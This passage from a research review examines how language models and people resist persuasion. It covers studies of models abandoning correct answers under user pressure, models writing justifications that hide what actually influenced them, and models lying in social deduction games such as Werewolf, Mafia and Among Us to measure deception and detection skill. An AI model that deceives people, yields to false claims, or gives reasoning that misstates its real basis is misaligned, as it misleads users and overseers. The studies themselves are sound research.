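They used almost 10,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and kept only those that the receiver had answered correctly. The persuader had to treat a wrong answer as completely true and explain why it made sense. The receiver then saw this explanation and answered the question again with a single letter. The *persuaded rate* is the share of cases in which the receiver switched to the persuader's answer:

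persuaded rate = switches to the persuader's answer / all attempts

A receiver could also keep its original answer, choose a different wrong one or give no valid answer.

Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, had a thinking mode that could be switched on or off. When the persuader sent only its finished message, thinking mode in the receiver lowered the persuaded rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points. When the persuader also sent the reasoning it had written beforehand, thinking mode lowered the rate by 10.4 points. These figures replace the larger reductions of 7.82% and 29.68% in the paper's first version.

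Ordinary models also resisted slightly better when prompted to think step by step. The effect was smaller than that of thinking mode, perhaps because these models were not specially trained to reason.

In the experiment, the correct answer was always option A and the persuader's answer was always option D, so a model that tends to choose A would look resistant even if it ignored the argument. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with the two positions swapped and found the same pattern across models, though the persuaded rates changed. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

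Thinking mode was less consistent on matters of opinion. In another test, Hunyuan-7B rated its support for claims from 1 to 5 before and after reading an argument. Zhao and colleagues measured the change in nearly the same way as Bozdag and colleagues, where a score of 1 means the receiver moved all the way to the persuader's position. The table shows the average scores.

| Persuader | Hunyuan-7B with thinking | Hunyuan-7B without thinking |
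|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Hunyuan-7B with thinking | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hunyuan-7B without thinking | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The paper highlights the first row, but thinking mode made little or no difference against the other three persuaders.

Weaker receivers were easier to persuade in this study, possibly because stronger ones are better at finding objections. But stronger receivers might also just know the answers better, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the number or quality of the objections each receiver found.

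The same problem affects a comparison by Li and colleagues, who tested nine reasoning models on 700 questions. After each correct answer, they sent eight challenges in random order, such as asking whether the model was sure or telling it that most people disagreed. Eight of the nine models kept their correct answers better than GPT-4o, which does not write out reasoning before answering, by small to moderate margins. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest initial accuracy, at 94.9%, but averaged 86.3% across the challenges. The reasoning models were also newer than GPT-4o and more accurate to begin with.

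Most of these challenges contained no argument, so a model could resist them without finding a flaw, just by recognizing that it had no new reason to change its answer. Li and colleagues also challenged only correct answers, so their results do not measure discernment.

### Long messages with little in them

Thinking mode did not reliably make persuaders' messages more convincing. When persuaders sent only the message, thinking mode changed their persuaded rate by −8.7 points for Gemini, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. But sending the reasoning along with the message raised the rate by about 21 points on average.

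To check whether this shows that receivers respond to good reasoning, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text. They ran this check on only one pair of models, with Hunyuan-7B as persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as receiver.

| What came with the persuader's message | Persuaded rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
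| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

Padding had most of the effect of real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion had more. Adding the conclusion just once more, surrounded by padding, produced a rate of about 73%. Longer padding also had a larger effect, with a rate of 47.0% for 20 tokens (pieces of text) and 67.8% for 1,000. The padding contained no argument, so the receiver could not have been responding to the quality of one.

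The content still mattered in some cases. With another model's reasoning added, the persuaded rate was well below the rate for the message alone, probably because that reasoning often conflicted with the persuader's conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B may therefore notice a contradiction but miss that a long passage contains nothing relevant.

This receiver also had no thinking mode and had to reply with one letter. A model that could reason before answering might dismiss the padding. Thinking mode helped more when persuaders shared their reasoning, which is consistent with this, but Zhao and colleagues did not report how receivers in thinking mode responded to padding.

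Zhao and colleagues did test a prompt that asked receivers to counterargue by identifying misleading or irrelevant statements in the persuader's message, explaining why these should not affect the answer, and then deciding from the facts. The persuaded rate fell for every receiver tested. This is probably the most direct evidence that producing objections helps a model resist, but the prompt also warned that the other participant might be "persuasive but wrong" and let receivers write before answering. Either of these could have helped by itself. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt can also stop a model from accepting useful corrections.

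### Reasoning towards the wrong answer

Thinking mode can also help a model accept a bad argument. One question in Zhao and colleagues' test asked which animals' influenza viruses had caused most pandemics. The persuader argued for humans, saying that a virus has to adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic. In its written reasoning, the receiver repeated this point, decided that the key issue was adaptation rather than the virus's origin, and chose humans. It replaced the original question with one that fitted the persuader's answer, much as GPT-4o-mini did with the immortality of elves.

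Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested whether faulty reasoning of this kind causes the wrong answer. They used five models that reason about images, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-Mini, and questions that each model got right when left alone. When a user simply stated a wrong answer, the models adopted it 58% of the time on average. Their reasoning and their answers nearly always went wrong together.

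The researchers then took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, left the user's claim in place, and let it give only a final answer. This restored 79.2% of the correct answers on mathematics problems but only 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images.

The mathematics result suggests that the user's claim did much of its damage by changing the model's reasoning. The models may have just copied the conclusion of the restored reasoning, but they could have done that for the pathology questions too. Islam and colleagues think the pathology answers depended less on multi-step reasoning and more on how the model read the image or how far it deferred to the user.

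In another version of the test, the model answered before the user disagreed, so its own correct reasoning was already in the conversation when it responded to the disagreement. Grok 4.2's rate of giving in fell from 36.9% to 10.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40.1% to 51.2%. Having a good argument for the right answer therefore protected one model but not the other, although being asked to reconsider may also have added pressure.

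A model can find the relevant evidence and still follow the wrong answer. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models were shown another model's wrong answer to questions they could answer correctly alone. On one set of questions, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced errors in two of the four models and increased them in the other two, but none of these changes was statistically significant. On another set, the model that improved most still followed the wrong answer on nearly half of the questions it could answer correctly alone.

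Two people then read 60 examples of the reasoning behind these mistakes. They agreed almost perfectly that the receivers had cited relevant evidence before following the other model anyway. These receivers had the material for an objection but did not give it enough weight, so getting better at finding objections would not have helped them much.

Models miss some flaws altogether, and they can't object to an error they never check for, however much they write. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking mode on and off. In both modes, the models' ratings of sources with impossible statistics were within 0.03 of their ratings of sources with valid ones. For three of the four models, thinking mode slightly increased the effect of presenting a source's methods plausibly.

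Reading someone else's reasoning can create a similar problem. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested weaker models as judges of other models' answers. On one set of questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct, but Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of them without seeing the reasoning behind them, and more when it saw the reasoning. The paper suggests that reasoning can be coherent when it starts from a mistake, so a judge that checks only whether each step follows from the last will miss the error.

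Written objections may also have little to do with how a model chose its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that subtly nudged GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers. The models wrote detailed justifications for those answers without mentioning the nudge, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Those models are old, and Islam and colleagues' mathematics result shows that reasoning can affect the answer, but a model that writes a convincing objection may still have kept its answer for other reasons.

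### Asking models how confident they are

People tend to resist persuasion better when they know what they think and feel sure it is correct. Huang and colleagues tested whether something similar works for language models by asking them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5. The models then received up to four persuasive messages about facts, medical research or hate speech.

Asking the models for their confidence usually made them easier to persuade. Average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question type. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, and Qwen 2.5-72B became less resistant in every condition. The largest drops were on hate speech, where Qwen 2.5-7B went from keeping its answers 61.1% of the time to 4.9% in the basic version of the test.

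Two of the weaker models resisted arguments better when asked for confidence scores. Mistral 7B kept its correct answers to medical questions 28.1% of the time with the scores, up from 4.7% without them. Llama 3.2-3B improved somewhat, mainly on hate speech. Asking for confidence therefore does not always weaken a model's resistance, but it is not a dependable defence.

When models changed their answers, their confidence had usually fallen over several messages first. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating confidence might bring out doubts that would otherwise have had no effect. Alternatively, the scores may have little connection to how firmly the model holds its answer. Neither explanation has much to do with counterarguing, since a model can give a score without thinking of any objections. A prompt telling models to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments raised resistance,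 from 60.1% to 95.0% for GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers did not test whether it also made models reject sound arguments. They also tried adversarial fine-tuning, but the results varied widely between models.

Confidence is not very informative in reasoning models either. Li and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities that models gave to the words of their final answers. It averaged 93.5% and was nearly as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, choosing the one with higher confidence would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

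Li and colleagues think that these models become more confident by writing long justifications, but they did not test the same models without reasoning. They also tried adding the confidence scores to the conversation, which had helped ordinary models stay consistent. GPT-5.1 averaged 98.5% accuracy under challenge without scores, 98.3% to 98.4% with its real scores and 98.9% with random ones. The differences are tiny, but the real scores clearly didn't help.

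## Does practice at deceiving teach people or models to detect deception?

Skill at arguing might also protect a receiver by helping it recognise tactics. Someone who has used a tactic knows what it hides and what it leads the receiver to assume, so they might notice when another person tries it. For example, a person who has written fake reviews could spot one by its vague praise without knowing the product.

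Learning to distrust a tactic improves discernment only if misleading messages use it more than honest ones do. Charities and fraudsters both use emotional language, so a person who learns to distrust it will also reject some honest appeals.

### People who practise producing misinformation

*Bad News* is a browser game by the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden and the Dutch group DROG. It applies inoculation theory by having players produce misinformation. Over about 15 minutes, players build a fake news outlet and try to gain followers without losing credibility. They earn badges for six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting critics and trolling.

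In a 2019 study, about 15,000 players rated the reliability of a few tweets and headlines before and after playing *Bad News*, and they rated the misleading ones lower afterwards. The study had no control group, so in 2020 Melisa Basol and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 196 people in which the control group played Tetris. Reliability ratings of 18 fake headlines fell by about 0.6 standard deviations more among the *Bad News* players than in the control group. But the experiment included no real headlines, so a player who had become suspicious of all news would also have seemed to improve.

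Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham tested this possibility in 2023 by reanalysing five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. They used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the share of fake items that people catch against the share of true items that they wrongly reject. Each point on the curve uses a different rating as the cut-off for calling an item fake. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. A general rise in suspicion moves people along the curve without changing the area, so this method separates discrimination from the criterion.

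When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, but made them more likely to call any item false. On this analysis, practice at producing misinformation raised resistance to it by making people more distrustful of all news, including true news.

A team including Roozenbeek and van der Linden responded in 2024 with experiments that added a feedback exercise to the games, and found that the exercise improved discrimination. In a later meta-analysis, Almog Simchon and colleagues applied signal detection theory to 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants. They found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people more distrustful in general.

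The meta-analysis makes it less likely that inoculation only spreads distrust, but it covers videos and written messages as well as games. *Bad News* names and explains each technique while the player uses it, so players might learn just as much by reading the explanations. The success of the feedback exercise suggests that people benefit from practising detection, which is a different skill from producing misinformation.

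### Whether good liars are good lie detectors

Another way to test the idea is to compare people who already differ in how well they lie. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) reviews an experiment that the same researchers first published in 2012 as "You can't kid a kidder". They put 51 adults into groups of five or six and asked each person to agree or disagree with ten statements, such as one about banning smoking in public places. On each turn, one person spoke for about 20 seconds, following instructions on a card to give either their true opinion or the opposite one. The others judged whether it was a lie. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

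Wright and colleagues calculated two d′ scores for each person. One measured how well the person told other people's lies from their truths. The other measured how well other people told the person's own lies from truths, so a low score meant the person lied well. The correlation between the two scores was −0.35, so better liars tended to be better lie detectors.

The relationship was modest, with one skill accounting for about 12% of the variation in the other. With 51 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.08 to 0.57. Most participants were also poor detectors, judging 54.1% of statements correctly when guessing would give 50%.

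General intelligence does not seem to explain the link. Neither skill correlated significantly with IQ or with measures of empathy and emotional awareness, though only 31 participants took the IQ test. Wright and colleagues suggest that people might learn how deception works through everyday practice, and use that knowledge both to lie and to judge whether others are lying. But the participants received no training, so those who were good at both might just pay closer attention to others.

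*Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, a later study with the same task, also found the link. Two earlier studies had found no significant link, although one came close. Participants in those studies did not interact, which might explain the difference.

Pauses may be part of the explanation. In the 2012 experiment, people took an average of 6.5 seconds to start speaking when they lied and 4.6 seconds when they told the truth. The later study suggests that good liars can control this pause and that judges use it to detect lies. People who know to hide the pause may also know to listen for it in others. Language models usually receive only each other's text, so they would need to learn different cues.

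### Comparing levels and comparing models

Researchers often find that language models lie better than they detect lies. This gap does not show how the two skills correlate across models, so the better liars could be either better or worse at detecting lies.

The correlation between models' success at lying and their success at catching lies helps show whether the two skills go together, but the average gap between them does not. Suppose three models succeed with 60%, 70% and 80% of their lies, and catch 40%, 50% and 60% of other models' lies. Each model's success rate at lying is 20 percentage points higher than its catch rate, and the best liar is also the best detector. If the catch rates were 60%, 50% and 40% instead, the average gap would still be 20 points, but the best liar would be the worst detector.

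Researchers study both deceiving and detecting deception with *social deduction games*, in which some players have secret roles and must lie about them. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few werewolves know who their teammates are, and most of the other players know only their own role. Each night, the werewolves choose someone to kill. Each day, the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and can vote to remove a player. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

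In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 eight-player games, each with two werewolves, four villagers, a Seer who can check one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect one player. After each public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive and, if so, picked a type of deception, such as leaving something out, distorting a fact or inventing one. The other players recorded whether they thought the statement was deceptive and how suspicious they were.

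The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 ended without a winner. Players flagged about 57% of the statements that speakers had labelled deceptive, but also 44% of those labelled honest, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. Agarwal and colleagues report precision of about 72%, meaning that speakers had labelled 72% of the flagged statements deceptive. Flagging statements at random would have given precision of about 70%, because speakers had labelled about 70% of all statements deceptive.

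The labels may be part of the problem. Villagers have little reason to lie, yet they marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, compared with 76% for werewolves. Agarwal and colleagues think villagers were often admitting to hedging or leaving things out. The results also conflict. The paper's summary gives 7,320 statements and says werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, while the breakdown by role covers only 324 statements.

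Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tells of a Lying Machine* that using a player's role as the label also has problems, because a werewolf can say something true and a villager can be honestly mistaken. They gave five models single remarks from Chinese Werewolf games, along with a few labelled examples. The models told ordinary werewolves from ordinary villagers with 61% to 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They might have done this by noticing how werewolves talk, without detecting any lies. For example, werewolves scored higher on a measure of emotional language, but the difference depended almost entirely on the word *tai* ("too"), which one werewolf used to call two matching reports too much of a coincidence.

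It can also be unclear whether a lie succeeded because the liar was good or the detector was bad. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used the same detector, GPT-4-Turbo, on 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o and 28 played by people. The detector named at least one of the two mafia members 52% of the time in the GPT-4o games and 59% of the time in the human games, compared with 38% and 40% for random guessing. GPT-4o may therefore hide its role slightly better than people do. But its messages averaged 110 words and the human ones six, so the detector's input was very different in the two sets of games.

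WOLF gives no separate results for different models, and Kao and colleagues tested only one model as a liar, so neither study can show whether models that are better at lying are also better at detecting lies.

### Ranking models as liars and detectors

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a game with three speakers. A mafioso has killed a fourth player, a detective knows who the mafioso is, and a villager knows neither of the other roles. Each player speaks twice, and then all three vote on whom to arrest. The detective and the mafioso usually accuse each other, so the villager has to decide which to believe. A villager can't do well by distrusting everyone, because rejecting the detective's claim means siding with the mafioso.

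In one game, GPT-5 Mini played both the detective and the mafioso, and Claude Sonnet 4 played the villager. The detective immediately said it had investigated the mafioso and knew the truth. The mafioso called the claim suspiciously convenient. Claude replied that it was leaning towards believing the detective, but then voted to arrest it.

The table shows how often each of the ten models won as the mafioso and as the villager. Each model played 500 games in each role, 100 with each of five models filling the other two roles.

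| Model | Wins as mafioso | Wins as villager |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 199 | 357 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 186 | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 178 | 272 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 177 | 418 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 163 | 313 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 142 | 289 |
| Mistral 7B | 133 | 278 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 126 | 295 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 105 | 288 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 280 |

The better liars were usually better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.49. With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly arise by chance. The main exception, Claude Sonnet 4, was the third-best liar but the worst detector. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.80. General capability may explain part of the relationship, because the three smallest models did badly in both roles. Leaving out those three but keeping Sonnet lowers the correlation to 0.39.

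In Costa and Vicente's game, every model won more games as villager than as mafioso, while in WOLF the liars usually won. The games have different rules. In Costa and Vicente's, a detective always knows the truth and survives to tell it. In WOLF, the werewolves can kill the Seer before anyone hears what it has learned. The gap between the liars' win rate and their opponents' therefore depends heavily on how much the rules help each side.

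Costa and Vicente also fitted a formula for the probability p that the mafioso wins:

log-odds of p = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth (unrelated to d′), and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. The researchers fitted the formula to some combinations of models and used it to predict the others. Its errors were 76.6% lower than those from always predicting a 50% chance.

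According to this formula, skill at detection is a tendency to believe whichever player makes the better case. If the detective is one unit more skilled than the mafioso, the mafioso beats a villager with v = 0.5 about 38% of the time and one with v = 2 about 12% of the time. If the mafioso is one unit more skilled, those figures rise to 62% and 88%. A more responsive villager therefore does better when the honest player is more skilled, but worse when the liar is.

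Grok 3 Mini's results fit this. The honest side won 92 of 100 games when Grok played all three roles, but only 28 when Llama 3.1 8B took over as detective. In about 70% of its games, Llama never revealed that it was the detective, so Grok often got no good case for the truth. Llama's own votes may also have caused some of the losses.

The rankings also depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced the long explanation of the rules with a very short prompt, the models' scores as liars correlated at only about 0.5 with their original scores.

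Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, found less sign of a link. They had 18 models play 2,054 games of a text version of a video game in which five crewmates do tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency, the players meet and vote on whom to eject.

Each model received one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Elo is a system from chess in which beating stronger opponents earns more points. If an impostor has rating R and the crewmates have an average rating of C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is:

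E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. An impostor that beats crewmates with the same average rating gains 16 points. One with a 400-point advantage has a 91% expected chance of winning, so it gains only about 3 points if it wins.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than other models, but as crewmates they were about as good as smaller models without reasoning training. Newer models also tended to be better impostors but not better crewmates. In a separate set of 400 games between two models, the larger Llama-3.3-70B did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. So better liars did not seem to be much better at detecting lies, but there was also no clear sign that they were worse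 at it.

The crewmate rating is a rough measure of detection, though, because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. There are also five crewmates and only two impostors, so one good detector affects the result less than one good liar. This could make models look more alike as detectors than they are.

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and found that those better at deceiving also tended to be better at detecting deception. The models played a game in which five players went on missions in settings such as a hospital or an insurance company, and each secretly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors tried to sabotage the mission without being noticed. At the end, cooperators could accuse someone or no one. False accusations lost points, so a model could not get a good score just by being suspicious.

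Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser. But the models chose their own roles, so these scores come from very different numbers of attempts. Claude cooperated about 95% of the time, which means its score as a liar comes from a small share of its missions. Gemini cooperated only about 20% of the time, so it had fewer chances to accuse anyone as a cooperator. Models may also have chosen to lie mainly when they expected to succeed.

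Olson and colleagues conclude that the abilities to deceive and to detect deception develop together. General capability could explain this result too.

### Teaching a model the tactics

A more direct test is to teach a model what deceptive tactics look like. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simplified form of Avalon, another social deduction game. Three good players and two evil ones go on quests in small teams. Evil players can secretly make a quest fail, and afterwards everyone discusses who was responsible. One good player, the Investigator, has to name both evil players.

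Saad and colleagues used language models to write the discussions for 250 games. They assigned each speaker one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking, telling half-truths or answering an accusation with another accusation. In separate steps, they generated the Investigator's reasoning, including how suspicious it was of each player and what it thought strong suspects wanted it to believe.

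They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to act as the Investigator. One version learned only the reasoning, while another also learned to name the tactic behind each remark. Reinforcement learning then rewarded both for identifying the evil players. The table shows how often each version, trained with the better of two reward schemes, named exactly the two evil players by the end of the game. It covers 25 new games from the same collection and 20 games played by people.

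| Version of Qwen3-8B | Generated games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for reasoning | 24% | 40% |
| Untrained, asked for reasoning and tactics | 48% | 20% |
| Trained on reasoning | 64% | 40% |
| Trained on reasoning and tactics | 72% | 35% |

On the generated games, the version trained on tactics did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 64%. But it led the version trained only on reasoning by just two games out of 25. Saad and colleagues trained the tactic version once and the reasoning-only version three times, with results between 60% and 68%, so the difference could easily be chance.

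Learning the tactics gave no advantage on the human games, where random guessing would pick the right pair 10% of the time. Both trained versions improved at identifying evil players during the games, but mainly because they found more of them, which can happen when a detector accuses people more readily.

Saad and colleagues reserved most tactics in their generated games for one side, which may explain why knowing the tactics might help there but not with people. Good players could share evidence but not cherry-pick it, for example, and only evil players could answer an accusation with one of their own. Recognising a tactic therefore often revealed which side a speaker was on. When real people play, an honest player may also cherry-pick evidence or answer an accusation with another.

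The model also never practised deceiving anyone. It learned to recognise tactics from labelled examples, so even a clear improvement would have shown that knowing about tactics helps, but not that a model has to use them first.

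## How arguing a side changes the arguer's own view

If good arguers find better objections or recognise more tactics, they should be harder to mislead. Self-persuasion could have the opposite effect. A person who has to argue that zoos should close will look for reasons to close them, such as cramped enclosures and animals that pace all day, and spend little time on reasons to keep them open. When someone later asks for the person's honest opinion, the reasons for closing zoos come to mind first, and the case for closing them may seem stronger than it did before.

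The effect of arguing a side on resistance depends on whether that side is right. Suppose that on some question a receiver normally yields to 20% of misleading arguments and 90% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2.12. After arguing for the wrong answer, it might yield to 40% of the misleading arguments, because they support the side it just argued, and to only 70% of the sound ones. Its d′ on that question would fall to 0.78. Arguing for the right answer might instead change the rates to 10% and 95%, raising its d′ to 2.93. The criterion would stay between −0.22 and −0.14 in all three cases, so the receiver would not become more stubborn or more gullible in general. Self-persuasion is therefore mainly a danger for people and models that argue for false claims.

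### Speeches for an assigned side

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King tested whether arguing a side changes the speaker's own view. Each of their American students gave a talk from an outline, as if they believed it, while two others listened. One talk predicted that many cinemas would soon close. On two of the three topics, the speakers' own estimates moved further towards the talk's position than the listeners' did. On the third, the speakers improvised less and moved no further than the listeners. In a 1956 experiment, King and Janis found that students who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than students who read one aloud.

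The listeners are a control because they heard the same arguments as the speaker. If speakers change their views more than listeners do, the extra change must come from making the arguments. To explain it, psychologists have suggested that speakers may search harder for arguments on their side, trust an argument more because they thought of it, or pick the arguments they find convincing.

Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith showed in 1959 that people can also change their view without making much of an argument. Students did a boring task, and the researchers then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more enjoyable than students who had not told anyone it was enjoyable. Those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher than that comparison group. Festinger and Carlsmith explained this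 with *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. The $20 gave students a good reason to lie. Students paid $1 had less reason, but could reduce the discomfort by deciding that the task had been quite enjoyable. In later experiments, people usually changed their view more when they felt they had chosen to argue for the other side.

### Experienced debaters

These students were not skilled arguers, and skill might protect people from persuading themselves. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested this in *Self-Persuasion* with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers announced a motion, randomly assigned each team a side, and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare without research. Because the sides were random, any difference in belief between them had to come from the assignment.

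Debaters answered questions just before the debate and again after it. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone, a result that would help the proposing side. They also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Because this question left out their own room, they were judging the strength of the case rather than their own ability. Finally, they chose one of nine ways to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

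The table shows how much more the proposing side favoured the motion than the opposing side did.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the case | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

The two sides had the same beliefs about the facts before they knew the motion. Fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to make their beliefs differ. The gap between their donations was distinguishable from chance only after the debate.

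Hearing the other side for an hour did not undo the shift. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed slightly and the gap in confidence grew slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Schwardmann and colleagues measured confidence after the debate only at the two online competitions, where the gap beforehand was already 6.9 points. The debaters had been listening, since they could name 3.5 arguments for the opposing side afterwards, compared with 2.8 before. The debates also reduced political disagreement about the facts. Debaters whose politics suited the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that supported it before speaking, but only 1.4 points more inclined afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap between assigned sides survived because debaters spent the hour arguing for those sides, while many were arguing against their own politics.

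More experienced debaters showed less self-persuasion about facts, but about as much in their confidence. The gap in factual beliefs was 10.0 points among debaters with less than the median number of years in debating and about 4.1 points among the others, while the gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. Debaters who had often reached the later rounds of big tournaments showed the same pattern. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the veterans may have known more of the facts. Still, the better arguers were no more prone to self-persuasion about facts than the weaker ones, and probably less so.

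Knowing about the effect doesn't seem to prevent it either. The adjudicators, who mostly come from the same debating community, predicted a gap of 7.7 points in confidence at the online competitions, and the actual gap was 7.2. They overestimated the gap in factual beliefs by about a third, predicting 10.5 points when it was 7.8.

Money made no clear difference. Debaters could win a prize for accurate estimates, with this chance of winning:

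chance of winning = 1 − (R − r)²

Here r is the probability the debater gave, and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs. It appeared to reduce the gap in confidence, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. The debaters' answers gave them about a 65.5% chance of winning, compared with 69.3% for adjudicators who had no side to argue, so having a side seems to have made the guesses a little worse. The facts were hard to guess even for the adjudicators, who would have had a 75% chance if they had always answered 50%.

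These effects are modest. The gaps in belief and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the average effect across the three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. The laboratory effects may have been larger because researchers picked especially divisive topics or because journals were more willing to publish large effects.

Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters changed their views partly because they put more work into arguments for their own side, as the explanation based on neglected reasons predicts. They also found that debaters scored higher when their beliefs happened to match their assigned side. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models, and Bozdag and colleagues found it in most of the models they tested. If good persuaders believe their own claims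 more, arguing well may have convinced them, or believing the claims may have helped them argue well.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted the dissonance experiments for GPT-4o. They had it write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, each in a separate conversation. They then told it that the next task was unrelated and asked for its true view of Putin's leadership, vision, economic record and effect on Russia, on seven-point scales, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. Compared with its overall rating after an essay on the normal distribution, GPT-4o rated Putin about one standard deviation higher after a favourable essay and about one standard deviation lower after a critical one.

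GPT-4o had read a great deal about Putin during training, so one short essay should have added little to what it knew. But language models continue the text in front of them, and a favourable rating is a more natural continuation of a favourable essay. To test this explanation, Lehr and colleagues ran a second experiment with 900 conversations. In half of them, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. They reasoned that if GPT-4o was only continuing the text, the illusion of choice should make no difference.

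The illusion made a difference. The table shows the shift in GPT-4o's rating relative to the essays on statistics, in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

About three quarters of the shift in GPT-4o's views occurred even when it had no choice about which side to argue, whereas people who are told which side to argue usually change their views little. Lehr and colleagues accept that carry-over from earlier text may explain this part of the shift. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays' quality and positivity to check whether GPT-4o had just written better essays when it could choose. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o shows something that works like a human sense of self, but left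 open how similar the underlying mechanisms are.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment but had GPT-4o write the essay in only some conversations. In the others, they supplied it in the user's message. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the essay's position whether or not it had written the essay. The same thing happened when the researchers used OpenAI's developer interface, and when they put the entire exchange into a single message with labels for who had written what.

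Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on choice. They argue that small changes in a prompt often alter a model's answers in ways people don't expect, so the effect of telling GPT-4o it could choose is not evidence that the model has a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the criticism.

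The supplied essays leave open the possibility that reading an essay shifts GPT-4o's rating and writing one shifts it further. Researchers would have to compare the sizes of the two shifts to test this.

### Separating writing from reading

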